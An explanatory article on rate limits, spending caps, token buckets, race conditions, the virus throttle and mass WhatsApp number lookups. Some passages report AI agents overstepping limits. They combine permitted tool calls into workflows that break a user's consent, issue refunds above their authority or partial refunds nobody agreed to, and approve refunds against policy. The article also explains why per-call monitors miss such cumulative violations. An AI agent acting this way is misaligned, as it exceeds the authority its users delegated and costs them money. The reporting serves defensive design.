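# Velocity limits, quotas and spending caps as coarse proxies for intent

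## What limits on rate and amount measure, and why they stand in for intent

A rate limit is a ceiling on the number of actions that a person, account or program may take in a period of time. Websites use rate limits against scrapers and floods of requests, card processors against fraud, and stock exchanges against out-of-control trading programs. Other limits cap totals or money, such as a monthly allowance or a daily withdrawal limit. All of these limits block or slow actions that would be acceptable in smaller numbers.

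Operators often refuse a request because they suspect the customer's purpose. They cannot question every customer about their plans, and dishonest customers would lie anyway. Counting what customers do is easier, so operators use the count as a rough proxy for intent. The proxy is only as good as the link between how fast or how much people do something and what they are trying to achieve.

A support worker at an online shop may issue refunds of up to $50. Before paying each refund, the software checks that the worker's role includes refunds, that the order exists, and that the amount is within the limit. One afternoon the worker issues 400 refunds of $40 in an hour, all to the same recipient, and every one passes. The worker is an authorized actor, meaning a person, account or program whose individual actions all pass the permission check. But the shop has paid out $16,000, at one refund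 every nine seconds, and anyone who looked at the whole hour would see that this was not support work.

### Why checking refunds one at a time misses the pattern

A permission check depends only on the request, meaning who wants to do what, to which order, and for how much. Apart from the order number, refund 400 has the same inputs as refund 1, so it gets the same answer. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between AI systems, describes classical access control as evaluating each request in isolation, under a policy that stays fixed for the session, without relating any action to the ones before it. Tightening the check doesn't help much. Even with a ceiling of $30 per refund, the same hour of 400 refunds still costs $12,000.

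A count over time provides information that a single request lacks. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) separates stateless policies, which depend only on information in the request, from stateful ones, which also depend on a running record. Peng's stateless example denies any transfer above 10 credits. The stateful version adds the proposed transfer to what the team has spent in the past 24 hours and denies the transfer if the total exceeds the team's budget.

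The same rule works at the refund desk. The software denies a refund of amount *a* if *S* + *a* > *L*, where *S* is the total already refunded to the recipient in the past 24 hours and *L* is a limit of $500. Twelve refunds of $40 bring *S* to $480. The thirteenth would bring it to $520, so the software denies it, 108 seconds after the first refund, and the recipient gets $480 instead of $16,000.

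The worker at the desk may also be an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools (a refund function, a mailbox, a web service), using permissions that a user has delegated to it. The usual safeguard is again a guard that inspects one tool call at a time, but Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a sequence of permitted calls can still break the user's overall policy. In one of their tests, an agent overstepped the user's consent by combining individually permitted steps in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that took account of how the steps combined eliminated the failures. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls such cases "cumulative" violations, which a monitor can detect only by relating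 the proposed action to earlier events.

Counting catches the simplest cumulative violations, which are taking too many actions or spending too much money, but it does not reveal the purpose of the actions. A theorem by Pandey and colleagues helps explain why. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it reveals. Suppose it offers different slots depending on whether a busy block is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting. Each proposal lists only free slots and breaks no rule, so the leak exists only in the difference between two runs. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these violations, because each run is compliant by itself.

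The theorem concerns disclosure, but a count of refunds has a similar problem. Suppose a conference is cancelled and a corporate customer has 400 bookings for it. The worker who refunds those bookings produces the same count as the thief, so a rule that depends only on the count must stop both or neither.

### Frequency, total, amount and ease

Several kinds of limit go under loosely interchangeable names. They differ in what they restrict.

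| Limit | What it restricts | Definition | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Frequency | A ceiling on the number of actions in a period of time | At most 20 refunds an hour per worker |
| Velocity check | Frequency, per identifier | The payments industry's name for a rule that counts events tied to one card, account, device or address over a time window and flags or blocks above a threshold | Flag any card that receives more than three refunds in a day |
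| Quota | Total | A ceiling on total use over a long period or over the life of an account | At most 1,000 refunds a month per worker |
| Spending cap | Amount | A ceiling on money, per transaction, per period or per task | No more than $500 a day to one recipient |
| Friction | Ease | A delay, warning, puzzle or extra step that makes an action slower or dearer without forbidding it | A ten-minute hold on every refund after the third |

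Real systems usually combine these limits. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a rate limit in requests per second, a quota in tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) per month, and a monthly spending cap for each workspace. The Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, FedNow, lets banks set thresholds for dollar value and transaction velocity and vary them by customer segment, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*.

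Unlike the other limits, a spending cap per transaction requires no counting. Software can test each payment against the cap without a record of earlier payments. FedNow also has such a cap. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025) records that it rose from $1 million to $10 million for customer transfers in November 2025. The $50 ceiling at the refund desk was also a cap per transaction, so it did not stop the 400 refunds. Only a cap per period or per task takes earlier transactions into account.

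Limits also differ in what happens at the threshold. A hard limit refuses the action, while a soft limit warns, alerts or asks the actor to hold back. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both. A spend alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, whereas a hard spend limit makes further requests fail. Friction falls between the two, because the action remains available but takes more time or effort. One common form is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to separate humans from programs. *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows*, an entry in a 2023 list of security risks from the software-security foundation OWASP, recommends CAPTCHAs where transactions arrive impossibly quickly, alongside ordinary rate limits.

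### Sorting actors and capping damage

A limit can separate abusers from everyone else, on the assumption that abusers act faster or in larger amounts. It can also cap the damage any actor can do. The same limit may do both, but the justification for each is different.

Velocity checks are mainly used to separate likely fraud from legitimate activity. PXP's *Velocity Check*, an entry in the payments company's glossary, states that most legitimate cardholders make a few transactions a day, from a consistent set of devices, addresses and email accounts. Fraudsters, according to Adyen, another payments company, reuse one email address for clusters of transactions because creating new addresses takes time. Retailers apply similar reasoning to their own staff. After one case of refund fraud, the car news site Motor1 listed warning signs that include an excessive number of refunds by one employee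 and several refunds to the same card, both of which would apply to the worker with 400 refunds.

This kind of evidence is useful only as long as the habit behind it lasts. Adyen's rule works because creating a new email address is a nuisance, so people reuse the ones they have. If a fraudster uses a script to create a thousand addresses, the count per address no longer distinguishes the fraudster from legitimate customers.

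Limits can cap damage without any such theory of how abusers behave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers companies a gateway with spending limits for each developer. It calls the limits a circuit breaker because without them, one runaway fleet of agents could use up everything the organization has committed to spend. This could happen without anyone meaning harm. Digital Today reports that an IBM vice president described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. It is hard to say what intent a velocity check could have detected there, but a daily cap on refunds would still have limited the cost.

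The useful quantity here is the loss bound, the most that can be lost under a limit before someone intervenes. For a cap of *C* per period and an intervention after *T* periods, it is roughly *C* × *T*. If the shop allows $500 a day to one recipient and somebody checks the books after three days, that recipient can take at most $1,500. The bound is approximate in practice; OpenAI warns that recorded spending can slightly exceed a hard limit because enforcement takes time to spread through its systems. But it applies whether the cause is theft, human error or a faulty program, and no sorting rule can provide such a bound.

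But a cap does not make the spending below it correct. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test similar to the refund desk example. An operator asked an AI support agent for an immediate $1,200 refund, but the agent's role allowed only $500 per call. The agent should have passed the request to someone with more authority. When the platform did not enforce this limit, a refund went out in 54 of 60 trials. When it did, no refund above $500 went out in 60 trials, but in nine of them the agent issued a $500 partial refund that the customer had not agreed to, and in three more it failed to complete the handover. The agent handled the request correctly in the remaining 48.

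Many operators want one set of limits to have both effects. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists preventing abuse and reducing unintentional overspending as aims. New customers may start on lower limits while they build up a history, a sorting measure that the page presents as part of fraud prevention. The standard tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. The $500 cap applies equally to a thief with a stolen access key and an honest programmer with a faulty loop.

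### Where pace and purpose come apart

Sorting by pace would be easy if everything harmful were fast and everything innocent slow. All four combinations occur.

Card testing, in which criminals submit many small or failed payments to learn which stolen card details work, is the standard example of fast and harmful activity. A case at a Texas restaurant is closer to the refund desk. *A Chick-fil-A worker got fired and then showed up behind the register* (Gioino, 2026) reports the allegation that a former employee rang up roughly 800 orders of macaroni and cheese and refunded them to his own credit cards, for more than $80,000. He lost his job in October 2025, and the owner went to the police on 29 November. The first failure was in access control, because he was no longer authorized to use the register. Still, counting refunds per card would probably have exposed the scheme early, regardless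 of who was using the register.

A company migrating ten years of customer records to a new system may send more requests in one night than in the whole previous year, and from the outside this looks a lot like theft of those records. Anthropic's limits can block honest bulk work like this. Besides its ordinary rate limits, the company applies a "ramp limit" on how quickly usage may grow, so a sudden jump can get requests refused even when the customer is below the permitted rate. It advises customers to start bulk jobs slowly and spread the requests evenly. It also exempts its separate batch service, where a single batch can hold 100,000 requests, from the ramp limit. That seems sensible, because it gives customers with honest bulk jobs a way to run them.

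The slow and innocent case is the ordinary working day, a dozen refunds to a dozen different customers. A well-placed limit never touches it.

Sorting by pace helps least with the remaining case, activity that is slow and harmful. A single payment to the wrong person adds only one to the count, and if the amount is within the cap, it differs from a correct payment only in who receives it. Even repeated harmful actions may stay within the limits. *Webster woman going to prison for stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of New York, 2023) describes an employee of the Wegmans supermarket chain who put through about 350 false prescription refunds between 2014 and February 2023, taking $568,021.69. She based the amounts on refunds that real customers had received and tricked the pharmacist on duty into approving them. She averaged about one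 refund every nine days, compared with one every nine seconds for the worker in the opening example, and took an average of between five and six thousand dollars a month. Any limit with enough room for a busy pharmacy's honest refunds would probably have let hers through.

She was not unusual among convicted fraudsters. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 fraud cases from US Secret Service files, most of them in banking and finance. In 57 cases, the culprit relied on authorized access or a non-technical way around the rules. Insider frauds went undetected for an average of almost 32 months. Those that lasted at least that long involved an average of 58 thefts, or fewer than two a month, excluding one extreme case with 756. The researchers warn that these schemes may never reach an activity threshold, such as a rule that a manager must approve transactions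 above $10,000.

It is less clear from these cases whether slow fraud also costs more. The longer half had an average loss of about $479,000, against $382,750 for the shorter half, but Cummings and colleagues concede that the data show no definitive correlation between duration and damage. Nearly all the cases ended in conviction, so they are weak evidence about frauds that nobody found. In more recent figures, losses rise much more steeply with duration. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the accounting firm Porte Brown's summary of a 2026 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. About 5 percent of the frauds lasted that long, while a third ended within six months.

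Routine or impromptu audits uncovered 41 percent of the frauds in the Secret Service files. Software was known to have played a part in detecting 6 percent.

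## How a limit is counted and enforced

To enforce the refund desk's cap of $500 a day per recipient, the software has to keep a running total for each recipient. Several methods can do this, and they differ in how much data they store and how large a burst they let through.

### Windows

The simplest method is a fixed window. The system keeps one counter for each counting key (the account, card, device or address it tracks) and adds one for every action. Once the counter reaches the limit, the system refuses further actions until the period ends and the counter resets to zero.

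A counter that resets at fixed times can allow up to twice the limit in a short period around each reset. Under a limit of 100 actions a minute, a customer can take 100 actions in the last two seconds before noon and another 100 in the first two seconds after it. That makes 200 in four seconds, although the counter never went above 100. Caps on money have the same problem. If the refund desk's $500 cap reset at midnight, one recipient could get twelve $40 refunds just before midnight and twelve more just after, for a total of $960 in under four minutes.

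Some systems start the window at the customer's first action instead of on the clock. This barely reduces the possible burst, because under a limit of 100 a customer can open the window with one action, take 99 more in its last second and another 100 in the second after that. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to the Python library limits, still recommends fixed windows where memory and speed are critical and occasional bursts are acceptable.

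An exact sliding window has no reset. The system stores a timestamp for every action. When a new request arrives, it discards the timestamps that are more than a minute old, counts the rest, and refuses the request if there are already 100. The drawback is that a limit of 5,000 requests an hour can require the system to store 5,000 timestamps for a single client and go through them again at each request.

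Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites, settled on an approximation that needs only two counts. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, gives an example with a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the current one, which began 15 seconds ago. Three quarters of the previous minute still fall within the last 60 seconds, so the system counts three quarters of the 42:

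42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5

The client is just under the limit, and one more request takes it over.

The estimate assumes that the client spread the 42 requests evenly. If they all came in the last ten seconds of the previous minute, the true count is 60, well over the limit. This seldom mattered in Cloudflare's traffic. Desgats reports that in a check of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003 percent of requests. The system failed to block three sources that exceeded their limits by less than 15 percent, and every source it did block had exceeded its limit. Those figures describe ordinary traffic, though, and a client that timed its requests to exploit the formula could exceed its limit by more.

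Let's Encrypt ran into a different problem with long windows. It issues free certificates, the files that let a browser verify a website's identity, and most of its limits ran over a week. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, recounts that subscribers could use up a week's allowance in moments by repeating a request, and then had to wait out the rest of the week. Many of them had presumably done nothing worse than misconfigure a program.

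### Buckets

A token bucket restores the allowance gradually. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second, and each action uses one. The system stores the number of tokens and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the system adds the tokens earned since then, up to the maximum *b*. If there is at least one token, it removes one and allows the action. Otherwise it refuses the action and removes no tokens. Larger actions can use more tokens, so a $40 refund could use 40.

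In any period of *T* seconds, the bucket allows at most *b* + *rT* actions, because it starts the period with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rT* more. With a capacity of 10 and one new token a second, a customer can take at most 10 + 1 × 60 = 70 actions in a minute, by taking ten at once and then one a second. Over a day the initial burst hardly matters, since it raises the maximum only from 86,400 to 86,410.

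A bucket still allows bursts, but it gives the operator a separate setting for them. The table compares the methods for a nominal limit of 100 actions a minute.

| Method | What it stores per key | Most actions in any 3 seconds | Most actions in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One count | 200 | 200 |
| Exact sliding window | Up to 100 times | 100 | 100 |
| Two-count sliding window | Two counts | 105 | Nearly 200 |
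| Token bucket, capacity 100 | A token count and a time | 105 | 200 |
| Token bucket, capacity 10 | A token count and a time | 15 | 110 |

The small bucket is the strictest over three seconds and slightly looser than the exact window over a minute. But it would also stop an honest customer who needs to do 30 things at once. Desgats lists the extra setting as a drawback, because average rate and burst size are not always easy to tune. (All of these methods count actions. Counting different recipients takes more storage, because the system has to recognize the ones it has seen before.)

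A leaky bucket fills with each action and drains at a steady rate. If the system refuses any action that would make the bucket overflow, it makes the same decisions as a token bucket with matching settings. The name "leaky bucket" also refers to a queue that releases actions at a steady pace.

The generic cell rate algorithm, which comes from telephone and data networks, makes the same decisions as a token bucket but stores only one time. That is the theoretical arrival time, or TAT, when the next action would be due if the actions came evenly spaced. The operator chooses the spacing *I* and a tolerance *τ* (tau) for how early an action may come. For an action at time *t*, the algorithm works as follows:

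1. If *t* < TAT − *τ*, refuse the action and leave the TAT unchanged.
2. Otherwise allow it, and set the TAT to *I* plus whichever is later, *t* or the old TAT.

A spacing of one second and a tolerance of nine seconds give the same limit as the ten-token bucket. Ten actions at time 0 push the TAT to 10 seconds. An eleventh may not come before 10 − 9 = 1 second, so the system refuses it and can tell the client to wait one second. The "whichever is later" rule keeps unused credit from accumulating. Without it, a customer idle for an hour would have a TAT an hour in the past and could take more than 3,600 actions at once.

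Let's Encrypt used this algorithm to replace a system that counted rows in its main database at each check. Frank reports that operations on that database fell by 80 percent after the change. The new system held over 30 million TATs at its peak without a noticeable slowdown.

### What to do with the excess

The obvious response to an action over the limit is to refuse it. This takes the operator little effort, but an honest customer has to notice the refusal and try again. The system can instead queue the action for later. Delay suits bulk work with no deadline, such as the 400 refunds for a cancelled conference. It does little against a thief, who gets the same money later unless somebody reviews the queue first. The queue also keeps growing if requests keep arriving faster than the limit allows.

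Data networks can use a gentler option, marking traffic over the limit as low priority, carrying it when there is room and dropping it first when there is congestion. This works because excess traffic does harm mostly by crowding out other traffic. It makes less sense for refunds, since a fraudulent refund does the same damage however few other refunds are being processed.

Asking for proof, such as a CAPTCHA or a second login check, lets a customer continue after some effort. A CAPTCHA helps show whether a person is present, and a second login check helps show whether the account holder is the one acting. Neither check would have stopped the worker at the refund desk, who was a person using their own account.

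Suspending the account is the harshest response, because it also stops actions that were within the limit. A narrower suspension can avoid much of that harm. Let's Encrypt uses the term "zombie clients" for programs that kept requesting certificates and failing, often because a domain had expired. Frank reports that they made nearly half of all order attempts and almost never succeeded. Let's Encrypt now counts consecutive failures for each pair of account and domain, and pauses only the pairs that fail too many times in a row, so an account with one failing domain can keep renewing certificates for its others.

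The severity of the response should depend on how confident the operator is that the excess is harmful, and a count alone gives little confidence. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a proposed web standard, defines separate explanations that a server may send for an exceeded quota, a temporary shortage of capacity, and a pattern of requests that suggests unintentional or malicious behaviour. Only the last involves a guess about the client's intent, and it covers both faulty programs and attackers.

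### Refusals and retries

When a client exceeds a rate limit on the web, the server normally refuses the request with the code 429, "Too Many Requests". *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced the code and allowed servers to include a Retry-After field stating how long the client should wait. It left each server to decide how to identify users and count requests.

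A client that retries before the waiting time is up adds to the load that caused the refusal. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and 1,200 new ones arrive every second. It refuses 200 in the first second. If all refused clients retry a second later, the server receives 1,400 requests in the next second, then 1,600, and by the fifth second 2,000, half of which it must refuse. Sending refusals takes work too, so Nottingham and Fielding allow an overloaded server to drop connections without answering. If the surge is short, waiting longer to retry gives it time to pass.

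If a thousand clients are all due to retry at noon, they will arrive at once, a problem engineers call a thundering herd. This is one reason Polli and colleagues express the time in seconds from the response rather than as a clock time. The usual remedy on the client's side is randomized exponential backoff, in which a program roughly doubles its wait after each failure and adds a random amount.

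Google's own quota system lacked this protection when it failed on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. Faulty quota data crashed the quota-checking programs worldwide. When they restarted in the larger regions, they all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

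Operators also have to decide whether refused attempts count towards the limit. In the token bucket described above they do not, so a client that keeps retrying can act again as soon as a token is available. If refused attempts do count, a program that retries every second can keep itself locked out indefinitely. That may be reasonable when someone is guessing passwords, but it's harsh when the cause is a faulty loop.

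### Two requests at the same moment

All of these methods need stored state, and a policy engine that judges each request alone keeps none. It can enforce a $500 daily refund limit only if another program looks up the day's total and passes it in, and that total may be out of date by the time the refund goes out.

Suppose a budget has $100 left and two $80 requests arrive together. The system checks the first request against the $100 balance and approves it, then does the same for the second before recording the first. The total spent is $160. The record may not show the overspending, because the system subtracts $80 from the original $100 for each request and writes a new balance of $20 both times.

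Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which step finishes first. Kettle's 2023 study of such flaws in websites, *Smashing the state machine*, describes the typical exploit as a "limit-overrun" attack, which uses the gap between a check and the action it protects. Most of Kettle's case studies concern email verification, so there is better evidence on spending limits in other sources.

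The costliest case was at Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) describes how, in March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests, which overdrew accounts before the exchange had updated their balances. The attacker took all the bitcoins stored there, and Flexcoin had to close.

Warszawski and Bailis then examined 12 widely used online shop programs and found 22 flaws of this kind. Nine of the programs offered gift vouchers, and eight of those let a customer spend a voucher beyond its limit. The researchers tested their own installations rather than live shops, and for eight of the 22 attacks they slowed the database connection by a fifth of a second. Individual shops may have fixed their copies. Still, the programs ran on about two million websites, and the documentation the researchers read mentioned none of the necessary changes.

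These flaws can go unnoticed for years because most shops rarely handle two conflicting requests at once. A database can treat a group of steps as a single transaction and keep it separate from others, but this prevents the flaw only if the programmer has put the check and the update in the same transaction. In 17 of the 22 cases they were not, so the flaw remained even at the strictest database setting.

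More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *RACEDB*, Chen, Kwon and Lee tested 14 web applications written in PHP and found 39 such races, 18 of them previously unknown. In one shop program, two customers could both redeem a single-use coupon. The program counted earlier uses before it recorded the new one, so two simultaneous orders could both get a count of zero.

### Reserving the money first

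The repair is to make the check and the deduction a single atomic step, meaning that no other request can come in between. For an action with a fixed price, that is enough. Often the final cost is unknown at the start, as with an AI agent's call to a language model, where the price depends on the length of the answer. The system then has to reserve the most that the action could cost:

1. In one atomic step, check that the maximum cost fits within what is left, and set that amount aside.
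2. Carry out the action.
3. Record the true cost and release the rest of the reservation.

If $100 is left under a spending cap and two requests arrive, each for up to $80, the system reserves $80 for the first. That leaves $20 available, so the second request fails the check. If the first action costs only $55, the system releases the remaining $25, which brings the available amount to $45. Spending never exceeds $100, provided that no action costs more than the amount reserved for it.

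The method can refuse jobs that would have fit within the budget. If jobs could cost up to $80 each but usually cost $5, a budget of $100 lets only one run at a time, although 20 would normally fit. A more accurate estimate of the maximum cost reduces these unnecessary refusals.

If a program crashes between the reservation and the settlement, the money stays reserved. Before releasing it, even after an hour, the system should check with the payment service, because the payment may have gone through just before the crash or may still be in progress.

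A client faces a similar uncertainty when deciding whether to retry a request. Suppose it requests an $80 payment and the connection breaks before the answer arrives. Retrying may pay the recipient twice, but the payment may never happen if the client doesn't retry. To avoid this problem, the client gives each intended action one identifier and sends it with every attempt. The server stores the identifier with the result. If the same identifier arrives again, the server returns the stored result without charging the budget or making the payment a second time. Jena and Dalal (2025) propose a standard HTTP header for this identifier in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*.

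The server must also register the identifier atomically. Otherwise, when two copies of a request arrive together, it will find the identifier unused both times and process both. The client must reuse the same identifier when it retries a request. If it generates a new one for every attempt, the server cannot distinguish a retry from a second purchase.

### Counters spread over many servers

An atomic step is fairly easy on one machine, but a large service runs on many, which have to keep a consistent count. If ten servers each keep their own counter with a limit of 100, a customer whose requests reach all of them can take 1,000 actions. Giving each server a limit of 10 keeps the total at 100, but then a customer whose requests all reach one server gets only 10.

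A central counter is exact, but each request has to wait for its response. Desgats rejects this for Cloudflare because the delay across a worldwide network would be far too long and the central service would always have to be available. Traffic from one internet address normally reaches the same data centre every time, so Cloudflare counts requests separately in each data centre. Even within a data centre, the servers let requests through while they update the counts in the background. Once a client exceeds its limit, the system signals all servers in the data centre to start blocking it.

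Some excess requests get through during the delay before a limit takes effect. If the delay were half a second, a client sending 1,000 requests a second would get about 500 extra ones past the limit. That is acceptable for page views in exchange for a faster check, but if each request were a $40 refund, the extra requests would cost $20,000. A spending cap therefore justifies a slower, exact check, which a limit on page views usually does not.

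A system can enforce a spending cap by giving each server part of the budget in advance, say $10 out of $100, which the server can spend without checking the central budget again. The total stays within the limit, but one server may run out and refuse a customer while another still has money left.

An exact check also gives the service another way to fail. Google's systems check quotas on each external request, and in June 2025 faulty data reached every region within seconds. The disruption lasted three hours, according to Google (2025), and its engineers restored service by bypassing the quota check. The incident report reproduced by Ventrata says Google intends to make the system "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check fails.

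That is a sensible choice for a quota that mainly shares out capacity, since the outage did more harm than a few hours of excess use probably would have. It would be risky for a cap on payments, because anyone who could crash the counter would have no limit. A payment system therefore has better reason to fail closed and refuse payments until the counter works again, even though honest customers then have to wait.

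## Counting new targets instead of total volume

Suppose two people each send 300 messages in a day, one to eight friends and colleagues and the other to 300 strangers. A rate limit on messages treats them alike at any threshold. A distinct-target count, the number of different people, machines or records an actor has contacted or accessed, is 8 for the first person and 300 for the second.

Counting new targets works against abuse that depends on reaching them. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, must keep finding uninfected ones, and a scraper gains little by copying the same record twice. Most people, by contrast, return to the same contacts.

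Counting distinct targets would have been useless at the refund desk. The worker who sent 400 refunds to one recipient would have a count of one, while an honest colleague who served a dozen customers would have a count of 12. So an operator needs some idea of how the abuse works before choosing what to count.

### The virus throttle

Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard Labs in Bristol, began work on a limit of this kind around the time of the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001. He told ITBusiness.ca that the worms were much faster than anything his group had seen before. In his 2002 paper *Throttling Viruses*, he observed that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one connects more slowly and often returns to machines it contacted recently.

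Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version. Their program intercepts every request to open a connection from the user's machine. It stores a "working set" of up to five addresses and handles requests as follows:

1. If the address is already in the working set, the request goes through at once. If it isn't, but the set has a free place, the throttle adds the address and lets the request through.
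2. Otherwise the request joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same address. That address replaces the oldest one in the working set. If the queue is empty and the set is full, the throttle drops the oldest address, which leaves room for one new one.
4. Once 100 requests are waiting, the throttle blocks all further connections from the machine.

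A machine can therefore open any number of connections to its five most recent contacts, but it can reach only about one new address a second.

"New" means only that the address is not among the last five. If a program checks eight servers in rotation, each one has dropped out of that set by the time the program returns to it, so it counts as new again. This causes no trouble if the program checks each server once a minute, since eight new addresses a minute is far below the 60 that the throttle allows.

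These settings determine how long the throttle takes to stop a worm. If a worm tries *a* new addresses a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by *a* − 1 requests a second and reaches 100 after about 100/(*a* − 1) seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured the actual times for two real worms and for a harmless test worm whose speed they could adjust.

| Program | New addresses a second | Stopping time from the formula | Measured stopping time | Connections let through |
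|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.26 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.69 s | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.01 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.50 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| SQLSlammer | 850 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The formula works well at 20 addresses a second and acceptably up to 100, but at higher speeds the throttle stopped the worms much sooner than the formula predicts. To fill a queue of 100 in 0.02 seconds, a program has to send about 5,000 requests a second, so the fastest worms probably sent their requests in bursts. Nimda's speed is also uncertain, because Twycross and Williamson give it as 120 a second in one place and around 200 in another. Even at 200, the formula predicts half a second, twice the measured time.

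Slower worms make more connections before the throttle shuts them down. A worm that tries two new addresses a second runs for 100 seconds and makes about 100 connections. At 1.1 a second, it runs for almost 17 minutes and makes about 1,000. At exactly one a second, the queue never grows, so the worm never triggers the shutdown and can try 86,400 new addresses a day.

That is still a large improvement on a worm trying more than a hundred new targets a second, because people have more time to respond. In a magazine article on instant-messaging worms, Williamson conceded that throttling "cannot stop the virus". He described it as a way to slow and contain the virus until more definite measures are available, such as the signatures that antivirus programs use to recognize known malicious code.

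### Partial coverage

Twycross and Williamson also tested how well the throttle protected a whole network. They infected one of 16 vulnerable machines with Nimda on an isolated network and recorded when the others became infected, repeating each experiment ten times. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 machines in just over 20 minutes on average. Throttling 25 or 50 percent of the machines made little difference. With 75 percent throttled, the worm had infected only about half the machines after the same period, and it had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread at all.

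The poor results at 25 and 50 percent coverage make sense, because the throttle restricts a machine's outgoing traffic but doesn't keep a worm out. With half the machines covered, the other eight can still attack at full speed once infected, which is enough to spread a worm through a network of 16. Results from such a small network are hard to extrapolate to the whole internet.

The volume of worm traffic fell more evenly as coverage increased, by about a quarter at 25 percent coverage, more than half at 50 percent, and about 90 percent at 75 percent. Partial coverage was therefore useful, because Nimda's flood of connection requests had itself knocked out routers and firewalls.

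The throttle mainly protects people other than the user who installs it, so users have little reason to accept even a small inconvenience. An employer can solve this by installing it on every machine. An online service can apply the limit to all users from its own servers. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* proposes this for chat services and says it should be relatively easy to implement.

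### 63 billion lookups on WhatsApp

To show users which of their contacts have accounts, WhatsApp sends the phone numbers in their address books to its servers. The same function lets anyone submit made-up numbers and learn which belong to WhatsApp users. A permission check cannot easily prevent this, because an honest user might need any one of these lookups.

Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and checked them against WhatsApp between December 2024 and April 2025. They used one university server and five accounts, and each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second. At that rate, five sessions could check 126 million numbers an hour and finish the whole list in about three weeks. They found 3.5 billion accounts.

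The researchers did not try to hide. They had expected WhatsApp to block them quickly, but their only ban was temporary and resulted from their own mistake.

A single lookup reveals little, but the complete list would be valuable to spammers and dangerous for some of the people on it. It included 2.3 million numbers in China, which bans WhatsApp. About 57 percent of the accounts had a public profile picture. Within a few hours, the researchers downloaded 77 million pictures from accounts with the +1 country code, and software detected a face in about two thirds of a random sample. Someone could use such a collection to find a stranger's phone number from a photograph.

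The choice of what to count made a big difference here. The researchers put 50,000 phone numbers into each request, so at 7,000 numbers a second, each session sent only one request about every seven seconds. That is fewer requests than a person browsing the web makes, but the first request alone contained far more distinct phone numbers than any ordinary address book.

Counting total lookups would have exposed them too, but it would also count harmless repetition. A phone that checks the same 500 contacts every day makes 182,500 lookups in a year, as many as a scraper who looks up 182,500 different targets. Counting distinct targets separates the two, because the phone's count is only 500.

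WhatsApp once enforced a much tighter limit. An earlier research team hit a limit of 60,000 accounts a day in September 2019, according to the slides for Gegenhuber and colleagues' 2026 talk. If that limit had applied to each of the five accounts, 63 billion lookups would have taken about 575 years, though a scraper could use more accounts to finish sooner.

The researchers warned Meta, which owns WhatsApp, several times. In September 2024, before the large experiment, they told it that these parts of WhatsApp seemed to have little or no rate limiting. In March 2025 they specifically reported the danger of mass phone-number lookups, and Meta marked the report as a duplicate. In April they reported that they had carried out such lookups on a large scale. Meta sent a general questionnaire and then closed the report as "not applicable". The researchers reopened it, and in August they sent Meta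 a draft of their paper with a publication date. Eight days later Meta asked them to postpone publication and discuss the findings.

The work then moved quickly. The researchers helped test the countermeasures and confirmed that they were in place and effective by early October 2025. WhatsApp says that the study exceeded the company's intended limits and that it was already developing some of the defences. A WhatsApp vice president adds, in a University of Vienna statement, that the company has found no evidence of malicious actors using the method. This is only mildly reassuring, because WhatsApp apparently failed to notice the researchers doing the same thing openly from a single address.

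The central part of WhatsApp's fix is a limit on how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account. WhatsApp counts distinct accounts because a strict limit on the number or rate of queries would also restrict people who keep checking the same contacts. It also limits how many public profile pictures and "about" texts a user can retrieve over time.

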